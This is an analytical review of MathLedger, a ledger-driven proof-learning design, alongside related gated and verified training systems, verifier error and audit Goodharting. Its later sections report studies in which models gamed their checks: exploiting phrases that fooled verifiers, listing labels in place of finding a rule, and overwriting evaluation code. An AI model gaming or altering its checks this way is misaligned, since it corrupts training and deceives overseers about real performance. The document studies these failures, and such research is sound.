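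After these events, the system chooses to split into cases about 53% of the time, up from 50% at the start. Neither the rejection nor the abstention settles whether the statement was true. A rejection means only that this candidate proof was invalid, and an abstention may reflect a poor search method. A computer could settle any statement with seven true-or-false variables by checking all 128 combinations.

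### The formal results

Abdullah proves that the ledger is monotone: if *K*ₜ is everything accepted up to block *t*, then *K*ₜ ⊆ *K*ₜ₊₁. This follows immediately from the assumption that nobody removes entries, and it doesn't depend on whether the entries are true.

Like any hash chain, the ledger is also tamper-evident if the hash function is collision-resistant and the checker has a copy of the head that the operator cannot replace. Abdullah's proof has the same gap as Kao's for chains of different lengths. Tamper evidence also depends on what the Merkle root covers. Abdullah computes the root from proof IDs, and if these were just database numbers, someone could change a proof without changing the root. The field manual avoids this by hashing each proof's content and level of verification into the tree.

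The double commitment needs little more than collision resistance. Both roots are exactly 32 bytes long, so the hashed string can be split in only one way, and nobody can feasibly find another pair of roots with the same *H*ₜ. However, the policy appears in neither *L*ₜ nor *H*ₜ, and the ledger leaves out the rejections and abstentions that also change the policy. Abdullah therefore goes too far in concluding that every aspect of the system's state is tamper-evident. An auditor would need a separate manifest of file hashes that covers the policy and these rejections and abstentions.

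The remaining result concerns learning. Stochastic approximation is a family of methods that improve an estimate through many small, noisy steps. Abdullah shows that the update rule can be written in the standard form

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + ηₜ(*h*(πₜ) + *M*ₜ₊₁)

where *h* is the average change under the current policy and *M* is the random deviation from that average. This requires a policy that can be described by numbers, updates of limited size, and suitable learning rates. It says very little about whether the system learns, because any random change can be split into an average and a deviation. If somebody reversed the sign of Φ, so that the system favoured methods that failed, the proposition would still hold.

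Abdullah therefore does not claim convergence, which would require more assumptions, such as that the average update pulls the policy towards a stable point. The field manual sketches an argument that the risk J(πₜ) settles at some limit. But the argument assumes that updates reduce the risk on average, which a learning method has to demonstrate, and the limit could still be high.

The proposition also requires the learning rates to shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The experiments used a rate of 0.1. If that rate stayed constant, each step added 0.01 to the sum of squares, so the proposition does not cover those runs.

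### The experiments

The main experiment compared a learning rate of 0.1 with a rate of 0.0, which leaves the policy fixed. All runs used synthetic data and a synthetic verifier. Abdullah tracked Δp, which the paper describes as a proxy for the success rate. The field manual defines it as the slope of the success rate over successive periods, so rates of 40%, 45% and 50% would give a slope of five percentage points per period. In both conditions, Δp oscillated around the decision threshold.

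The verification checks ran in what Abdullah calls shadow mode, recording failures without stopping anything. In these experiments, "fail-closed" meant that a failed check limited what Abdullah could claim about the run, although the term normally describes a system that refuses to proceed when a check fails. All runs failed one such check, the variance gate, which tests whether the variation between the two conditions is within set bounds. In separate stress tests, the checks triggered as intended and reduced the permitted claim to the lowest level, which allows no claim about capability.

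The field manual describes the main experiment more favourably than the paper does. It reports a higher average success rate with learning switched on, repeated in three pairs of runs, but does not state the size of the difference. The paper, dated five days later, claims no improvement and reports that every run failed the variance gate, so its more cautious account is the better guide.

An automated audit checked the double commitment in 100 blocks and found all of them intact. This is evidence that the hashing software worked on that snapshot, but not about the quality of the proofs, because no real proof checker had examined them.

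Abdullah acknowledges these limits and disclaims convergence, general reasoning ability, performance on other kinds of problems and real-world use. He also describes the thresholds as fixed settings that nobody has shown to be good, and the rules in the registry as placeholders. He concludes that learning from a ledger is "technically feasible", but the experiments show only that software can connect recorded outcomes to policy updates, not that the updates help.

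### The public demo

The project's public demo implements less than the paper describes. The first version, locked on 2 January 2026, had no Lean verifier and no active learning loop, according to MathLedger's *Evidence Pack* (2026). MathLedger's *Version v0.2.14* (2026), locked on 7 January and the newest in the project's archive, lists the same gaps.

The demo can check only simple equations between whole numbers. According to MathLedger's explanation, it marks "2 + 2 = 4" as verified and "2 + 2 = 5" as refuted, and it abstains on "sqrt(2) is irrational" and on division by zero. "Refuted" therefore means the claim is false, while a 0 in the paper means only that the verifier rejected an attempt.

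The demo's record-keeping also differs from the paper's. It includes abstentions in the reasoning root, and it computes *H*ₜ without the "EPOCH:" prefix, so an auditor who followed the paper's formula would get a different value. According to MathLedger's *V0 Scope Lock*, the first version kept its records only in memory and lost them on restart. Users can download an evidence pack and recompute the hashes. According to the project's documentation, a successful check shows that the record is intact, not that its claims are correct.

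### Abstention counts as failure

Abdullah presents abstention as valuable, writing that the system is "rewarded for knowing what it does not know". The definition of J contradicts this because it counts an abstention the same as a failure.

Suppose one policy proves 60 of 100 statements and abstains on the other 40, giving it a risk of 0.40. A second policy proves the same 60 and submits guesses for the rest, two of which happen to be valid. Its risk is 0.38, so the policy that guesses does better under J. Abdullah criticises ordinary AI evaluations for penalising abstention in much the same way.

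With a perfect verifier, guessing only wastes computation, because no invalid proof enters the ledger. Guessing does more harm when the verifier is imperfect. If the verifier accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, a policy that submits 100,000 invalid proofs instead of abstaining will add about 100 false entries, each of which would count as a success in J.

One remedy is to give abstention its own cost *c*, between 0 and 1:

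J′(π) = Pr[V(*e*) = 0] + *c*·Pr[V(*e*) = ⊥]

An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* then has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, and abstaining has a penalty of *c*. With *c* = 0.25, the system should submit a proof only if it is more than 75% likely to be valid. Abdullah's J corresponds to *c* = 1, where any chance of success justifies a guess. The field manual acknowledges that J counts both failure and abstention as "bad" and leaves separating them to later work. The update rule could already separate them, since Φ receives all three outcomes, but it would then no longer minimise J.

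A policy that influences which statements the system attempts could also reduce J by choosing trivial ones. A system that proved only that P implies P would have zero risk. The field manual lists avoiding complexity as a known defect and proposes additional measures of a proof's structure. A fixed curriculum also limits the problem.

### Errors stay in the ledger

Suppose a bug makes the verifier accept the false claim that P implies "P and Q" for any P and Q. The system adds the claim to the ledger, and Abdullah's definition does not allow anyone to retract it. Later proofs can use it. The system could then "prove" every statement Q, including false ones, by taking any true statement as P.

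The error also affects the policy, because the system has raised the score of the method that exploited the bug. Lowering that score would not undo the damage, since the changed policy has already influenced which proofs the system attempted next, and those outcomes changed the policy further. The operator would have to restore a copy of the policy from before the error and rerun everything that came after.

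The field manual assumes that capable AI systems will look for flaws in their verifier, and it calls accepting an unverified claim "catastrophic". If somebody finds a flaw, the affected part of the system is supposed to halt until people have repaired or replaced the verifier. The manual also tells the system to recheck proofs whenever possible instead of trusting the ledger. A repaired verifier would then reject a false claim that the flaw had let through, even though the ledger still listed it as accepted.

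A ledger can preserve its history and still correct mistakes. The operator could append a revocation of the false entry, and the system would ignore that entry from then on. But the paper allows only new proofs to enter the ledger, so Abdullah would have to add another type of entry. The demo already handles abstentions similarly. An abstention is final, but a user can later resubmit the same claim as a new entry with its own outcome.

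### Replay without a succinct proof

Abdullah's design lets an auditor check a policy update by replaying it from the old policy, the recorded outcome, the learning rate and the exact formula for Φ, then comparing the result with the new policy. Checking a million updates means replaying all of them, and the auditor has to see the policy. The demo's evidence packs don't allow even this check, because the demo has no policy to update.

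MathLedger has no succinct proof that an update followed from the ledger. Proof-carrying data could provide one. Each message would contain the ledger head and a hash of the policy, and the compliance predicate would check that the recorded outcome and Φ turn the old policy into the new one. If the policy is just a set of search scores, proving an update would take far less computation than proving a training step for a neural network. The predicate would also have to confirm the outcome, by checking the verifier's signature or running the verifier inside the proof.

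### Threat model and comparison with other approaches

Abdullah designed MathLedger to prevent "silent drift", in which the rules for learning change without leaving a trace, and "policy laundering", in which people reinterpret afterwards what the rules allowed. Recording a hash of the rules before a run is a sensible defence against both, provided someone else keeps a copy of the hash.

The threat model assumes an operator who makes mistakes but does not cheat. It excludes a malicious verifier, a dishonest author of the rules and deliberate interference with the machine. These assumptions are reasonable for a research group that wants a reliable record of its own experiments, but too generous for an outside audit of a company that gains from a good result.

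The paper compares MathLedger with three other approaches:

| Approach | Learning signal | Auditability | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Human preference | Low | No |
| Verifier-guided generation | None during training; the verifier filters outputs | Medium | No |
| Proof-carrying code | None | High | Yes |
| MathLedger | Verifier outcome | High | Yes |

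The entry for proof-carrying code is accurate, since a host rejects any program without a valid safety proof and nothing learns from the result. The low rating for human feedback reflects common practice more than a limit of the method, because a developer could record every human judgement in a ledger. The row on verifiers leaves out systems that already train on checked outcomes. MathLedger's own row describes the intended design. Abdullah acknowledges the synthetic verifier in a note under the table, but the "Yes" for fail-closed also needs a qualification, because the checks in the experiments never blocked anything.

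## How learning from the ledger differs from passive auditing

The difference between MathLedger's closed loop and a passive audit lies in the update rule. Let *W* be everything a learner carries from one step to the next, *D* its new training data, *K* the ledger and *U* the training program. Designs fall into three kinds:

- **Passive:** *W*′ = *U*(*W*, *D*). The ledger records the update, and training ignores the ledger.
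- **Gated:** *W*′ = *U*(*W*, *D*) if the update passes a check, and *W*′ = *W* if it fails.
- **Driven:** *W*′ = *U*(*W*, *E*), where *E* is a set of entries from *K*.

Suppose a model attempts 100 mathematics problems and a checker accepts 30 of its solutions. In a passive design, the log records a success rate of 30% and the developer keeps training the model on textbooks. In a gated design, the developer also trains the model on textbooks, but keeps the new version only if it solves more than 30 problems. In a driven design, the developer trains the model on the 30 accepted solutions.

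Suppose three of those solutions are wrong. The passive log overstates the success rate by three points, the gated design may keep or discard the wrong version, and the model in the driven design learns from the wrong solutions.

A gate can ensure that a system never gets worse if its check is reliable. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove this in *Generalized Residual Closure* (2026) for a rule that adopts a new version only if it passes an audit and is at least as good as the old one by every declared measure. The result follows almost directly from the rule, and the theorem does not supply the audit. The developer also has to limit the number of attempts. If a useless update has a 2% chance of passing and the developer tries 100 of them, there is an 87% chance that at least one will pass.

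Gates can also control research done by AI agents. In *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026), a model from a different vendor audits each piece of work against written rules, and the next piece cannot proceed without a valid receipt. No model can overrule a failed scripted check. The software saves the verdicts in a git repository, which keeps a version history, but does not yet save the full exchanges with the models. This gate controls research results and does not change any model's weights.

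### A test of passivity

An auditor can test whether a design is passive by running the same training with auditing on and off and comparing the resulting weights byte for byte. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, did this with small neural networks on two simulated control tasks. The auditing software logged every action and turned the log into rules such as "in this kind of state, the agent pushes left". For all eight random seeds on both tasks, the networks trained with and without auditing were identical.

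The comparison requires exactly repeatable training and carefully designed records. For example, an early version of Liu's ledger hashed an annotation that had no effect on training, so identical updates could get different hashes.

Passing the test shows only that the software is passive. If a developer reads the ledger and changes the learning rate for the next run, the ledger has influenced learning even though the two compared runs matched. On a cluster that uses results as they arrive, the time spent on logging could also change which results arrive first.

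Liu also trained a version in which the record did influence learning. Whenever a rule covered the current state, the software forced the agent to take the rule's action. Every 50 episodes, it rederived the rules from the constrained agent's log. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions the software had forced. No rule was withdrawn in any of the eight runs, because the agent never tried the alternatives that could have shown a rule to be wrong.

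In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. The average fell from 327.0 steps to 271.6 when the rules influenced training, though three runs improved while five got worse. The agent learned nothing from forced actions, which made up between 37% and 74% of training steps. Its learning method adjusts the logarithm of each action's probability, and a forced action has probability 1, whose logarithm is always zero.

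The hash chain was valid throughout, so an auditor who checked only the ledger's integrity would have missed that the system was producing most of the evidence for its own rules.

### Admitting only verified work

Gates are useful when strangers contribute to training. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a language model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. Volunteers' computers generated the answers, called rollouts, and a trusted cluster updated the weights. Each round worked as follows:

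1. A worker downloads recent weights. A seed determines which problems it gets, so it cannot pick easy ones.
2. The worker generates answers and commits to some of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, using a method called TOPLOC.
3. A trusted validator recomputes those values for a random sample of the submissions and compares them with the commitments. It also checks that the worker used the right problems and did not cut answers short.
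4. Accepted files go to the training cluster. A worker whose file fails is penalised and expelled.

A blockchain records the workers' contributions, and an event on it triggers each validation. Making the commitments slows a worker by about 1%. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating and usually took less than a minute.

Workers run the model's code on their own machines and report the rewards, which matter most for learning. The gate's published checks test only whether a reported reward is within the allowed range, so a worker could apparently generate an answer honestly, report that a failed program had passed its tests, and still get the file accepted. Validators could prevent this by rerunning the tests.

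Training raised the model's score from 76.6% to 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, but lowered it from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues did not compare the run with one that had no gate, so these results show that gated training works at this scale but not how much the gate contributed.

Gauntlet scores contributions by their effect on the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants for AI work. Each participant trains on its own computers and submits a proposed change Δ to the shared weights θ. A validator measures the loss *L*, the model's prediction error, before and after applying a scaled-down version of the change:

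score = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ − βΔ)

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. Single scores are noisy and the validators could test only five participants per round, so they combined the results into a ranking over time. To catch copying, they also compared each participant's score on its assigned data with its score on random data. A participant that trained on the assigned data should usually score higher on it.

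The validator posts each participant's final score to the blockchain, where it determines payment. The score also determines who influences the model, because Gauntlet gives the 15 highest-ranked changes equal weight in the next update and excludes all others. The same framework would allow weights proportional to the scores.

Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion weights for 20,000 rounds, and it performed about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet in training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. However, it did worse than Llama-2-70B on several other tests.

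The system remains vulnerable to participants whose harmful changes still reduce the measured loss, or who send one very bad change before their rank falls. Rescaling every contribution limits the damage from a single bad change. Trust is also less distributed than one might expect of a blockchain, because in the 2025 run the validator with the most money at stake chose the list of 15. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found that across Bittensor, stake strongly predicts earnings while performance is only weakly rewarded. This weakens the incentive to contribute good work, even if Gauntlet's scores are accurate.

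### Learning from recorded outcomes

The best evidence that a system can learn from a proof checker comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof attempts proofs, Lean's kernel checks them, and reinforcement learning makes successful choices more likely. For a hard problem, it trains again, using only variants of that problem.

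*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) recounts that AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A later system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level in 2025. These results support the idea behind MathLedger, whose experiments used a synthetic checker. They also show that such learning does not need a tamper-evident ledger, though a ledger would let outsiders check which outcomes the system learned from.

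*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a ledger to decide when a robot should trust its predictions. The robot's world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen beyond what the robot's sensors can detect. When the robot relies on a prediction, the software records it as a claim, then compares it with what happens. The software groups the results by operating conditions, region and how far ahead the model was predicting.

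Suppose 22 of 25 comparable predictions were right, which gives a credit of 88%. If the threshold is 80%, the robot relies on the next such prediction. After three more failures, the credit is 22/28, or 79%, and the robot takes another look instead. A sensible threshold depends on how much worse it is to act on a false prediction than to take another look. If acting on a false prediction is five times as bad as looking again, relying on the prediction is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

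In a manipulation test, refusing predictions with low credit reduced the failure rate among the rest by 4.8 percentage points compared with refusing the same number at random. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points, so the benefit could be small. On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues could replay all 1,062 uses of a prediction from the records. The ledger guides the robot's decisions and trains a small component that estimates reliability, but the world model never changes.

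A prediction that the robot refuses may never get an outcome, so low credit can perpetuate itself, just as Liu's rules can. DreamLedger counters this with extra observations that can produce new outcomes. In simulation, Li and colleagues also tested randomly chosen refused predictions and found that these predictions did fail more often.

### A predicate for driven learning

The use of proof-carrying data suggested for MathLedger would also work for other driven systems. Each message would have the form (*u*, *R*, *t*, *h*), where *u* is the hash of the update program, *R* is the ledger's Merkle root, *t* is the step number and *h* is the hash of the learner's state *W*. After a message (*u*, *R*, *t*, *h*), the compliance predicate would accept (*u*, *R*′, *t* + 1, *h*′) if:

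- H(*W*) = *h* and H(*W*′) = *h*′.
- The ledger behind *R*′ contains everything in the ledger behind *R*, in the same order.
- *E* contains exactly the entries that a published rule selects for step *t*, and a Merkle path links each one to *R*′.
- A signature or proof shows that the named verifier gave the outcome recorded in each entry.
- *W*′ = *U*(*W*, *E*).

The central condition is therefore

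*W*′ = *U*(*W*, *E*), with every entry of *E* proved to be in the ledger

The selection rule prevents a company from training only on favourable entries. As with any ledger, the company could still leave attempts unlogged, and customers would have to compare *R* with a published copy. In reinforcement learning, each entry would need the hash of the model that made the attempt, because the usual methods assume answers come from the current model or a recent one. In *INTELLECT-2*, the answers came from models at least two steps old.

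| Part of the predicate | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Entries are in the ledger, and the ledger only grows | Merkle inclusion and consistency proofs | Code that checks them inside the training proof |
| The recorded outcomes are genuine | Signatures, proofs of inference, proofs of reward scores | Proofs fast enough for millions of outcomes |
| The update follows from the entries | Proofs of gradient descent and fine-tuning steps | A proof of a reinforcement learning update for a large model |
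| The steps form one chain | Recursion, accumulation and folding; Kaizen for a small image classifier | A chain for a large model that learns from a ledger |

None of the systems described so far combines all four. *PoGO* (2025) proposes a related blockchain design that uses Merkle proofs to show training progress, whereas Bittensor relies mainly on participants' judgements of one another.

The newest component is a proof for the reward. Many developers use a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and may buy its scores from another company. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a proof to each score that ties it to the request, the committed weights, the numerical settings and the verification program. An ordinary proof of inference shows only that some computation was correct. The researchers tested six kinds of substitution in the details around such a proof, such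 as attaching an old score to a new request. The proof remained valid after all six, but their complete check rejected every one.

For reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, making a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds and checking it took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. A partial check on a blockchain used about 217,000 units of gas. The integer version of the model ranked two answers in the same order as the original in only 93.5% to 99% of cases, so a trainer would have to use the integer version's scores.

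These proofs are too slow to use for every reward in a large run. One round of *INTELLECT-2* used 4,096 answers. At the measured speeds, proving a score for each would take 2.4 to 9.8 days on one prover, while the training cluster finished a round in about 22 minutes. Liao and colleagues recommend their system for delayed audits and payments. Their proofs also don't cover the quality of the reward model, so a biased model would produce biased scores with valid proofs.

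### Verifier errors in a loop

If the ledger contains a false acceptance, the joint predicate would guarantee that the system learned from it. How much harm this does depends on how often the model succeeds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and *a* the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. If it never rejects a right answer, the share of accepted items that are wrong is

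*a*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *a*(1 − *p*))

If 2% of failed attempts are accepted as successes (*a* = 2%), then 7% of accepted examples are wrong when the model succeeds 20% of the time, and 66% are wrong when it succeeds 1% of the time. A passive audit would report success rates of 21.6% and 3.0%, each less than two percentage points too high. But on the harder problems, a system that learns from the ledger would train on a set of examples that was two-thirds wrong.

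The effect of training on accepted answers depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. Suppose the model starts with a success rate of 1% and learns to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. If the verifier's errors are random, it judges each wrong answer afresh and rejects 98% of them, so repeated training removes most of the wrong answers. The success rate rises to 34% after one round and 96% after two.

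Suppose instead that the false acceptances all come from one trick, such as an opening phrase that makes the verifier accept any answer. The verifier then always accepts the 2% of wrong answers that use the trick. After one round, 34% of the model's answers are right and 66% use the trick. The verifier accepts all of them, so further rounds don't change these proportions. The success rate recorded in the ledger is 100%, but the true rate stays at 34%.

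Experiments show the same difference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. For random errors, theory predicts that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

*J* = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate)

Learning continues if *J* is positive, stops if it is zero and goes backwards if it is negative. In one study, a model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a weaker model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so the formula does not predict every case.

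Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. When a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. In another study, typical opening phrases could fool the language model that judged the answers, and after training, 94% of outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". A systematic error can stay harmless if the model doesn't learn to exploit it. In one study, weak unit tests raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

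False rejections affect what a model learns as well. One verifier wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

A verifier's accuracy can change during training because the answers it judges change, so measuring it only beforehand is not enough. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That measurement was made outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi hypothesize a similar decline for verifiers that have reference answers. They recommend measuring the verifier's errors on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

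### When the audit becomes the target

The main objection to learning from the ledger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. The share of accepted answers rises when the model improves, but also when it learns to fool the verifier, and the ledger alone does not show which has happened. A passive audit avoids this problem as long as nobody trains a model against it.

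One reply is to keep a separate test that the model never trains on. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, show that such a test can even supply the reward under strict conditions. Let ℰ(*W*) be the model's average error on a fixed, secret audit. The reward for each step is the reduction in that error:

*r*ₜ = ℰ(*W*ₜ₋₁) − ℰ(*W*ₜ)

When the rewards are added up, every intermediate error cancels:

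*r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ = ℰ(*W*₀) − ℰ(*W*ₜ)

If the error goes from 2.0 to 1.6, then to 1.9, then to 1.5, the rewards are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the total improvement of 0.5. This works only if the model receives the negative reward. If the designer replaced it with zero, the sum would be 0.8, and a model could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

A real audit has a limited number of questions, so its result differs somewhat from the true error. If the difference is at most Δ for every model that training could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts. For *N* possible models, *n* questions and errors between 0 and *B*, the bound

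Δ ≤ *B*·√(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

holds with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 possible models, *B* = 4.6 and δ = 5%, an audit of 512 questions gives 2Δ = 0.94, and one of 51,200 questions gives 0.09.

The bound is of little use for a large neural network. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If training could reach all of them, the audit would need over 500 billion questions to bring Δ down to a tenth of *B*. Training may reach far fewer, but nobody can assume that it does. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 questions, it appeared to improve by 2.39 on those questions but got worse by 1.50 on fresh ones.

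Scores alone can leak enough information to defeat an audit. In another test, an attacker never saw the 200 audit questions but received a score for each of 8,000 attempts. The apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24, about twice the permitted 1.64. Rounding the scores or releasing only one score reduced the excess to zero. Using a fresh sample for each score left an excess of 1.37, below the limit but still large. Protecting the audit therefore means either giving the learner less information or using more questions.

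In Mittal and Gupta's main experiment, the reward determined which puzzles a model practised. Accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 37.6% when the model practised all puzzles equally, so the practical gain was small. They checked the core of the theory in Lean, but that check doesn't show whether the audit measures what people care about.

Occasional checks by a reliable checker may also be too weak. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a reliable checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. Using the reliable checker every tenth step turned some permanent plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that had fooled the faulty checker.

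Another reply is to use a verifier that makes no errors, such as Lean's kernel, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits with "completely eliminating" mistaken reasoning. The kernel does reliably check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. A bad translation does limited harm in AlphaProof's training, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still correct mathematics, but it is much more serious when the ledger is used as evidence that the system solved the original problem.

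An exact check can fail completely if it tests the wrong property. In one logic benchmark, the checker tested only whether a model's rule gave the right labels. Trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A model that can alter its verifier can avoid the check. In one programming experiment, a model overwrote the evaluation code in almost all of its attempts, and its true success rate was 1.2%.

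The remaining reply is that the operator can roll the system back, which MathLedger would also require after a false acceptance. A driven ledger links each update to the entries behind it, so the operator can find the first update that used the false entry and restart from just before it. Passive logs often lack this link. But if the false entry first affected step 10,000 and the operator discovers it at step 60,000, the system has to repeat 50,000 steps.

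Rollback also requires someone to notice the error, and the ledger may not show it. In Liu's experiment, the system stopped collecting evidence that could have contradicted its rules. A model that has learned to game its checks produces a ledger full of successes. An operator therefore needs outcomes from outside the learning loop, such as results on fresh test questions or randomly chosen attempts that people check by hand.
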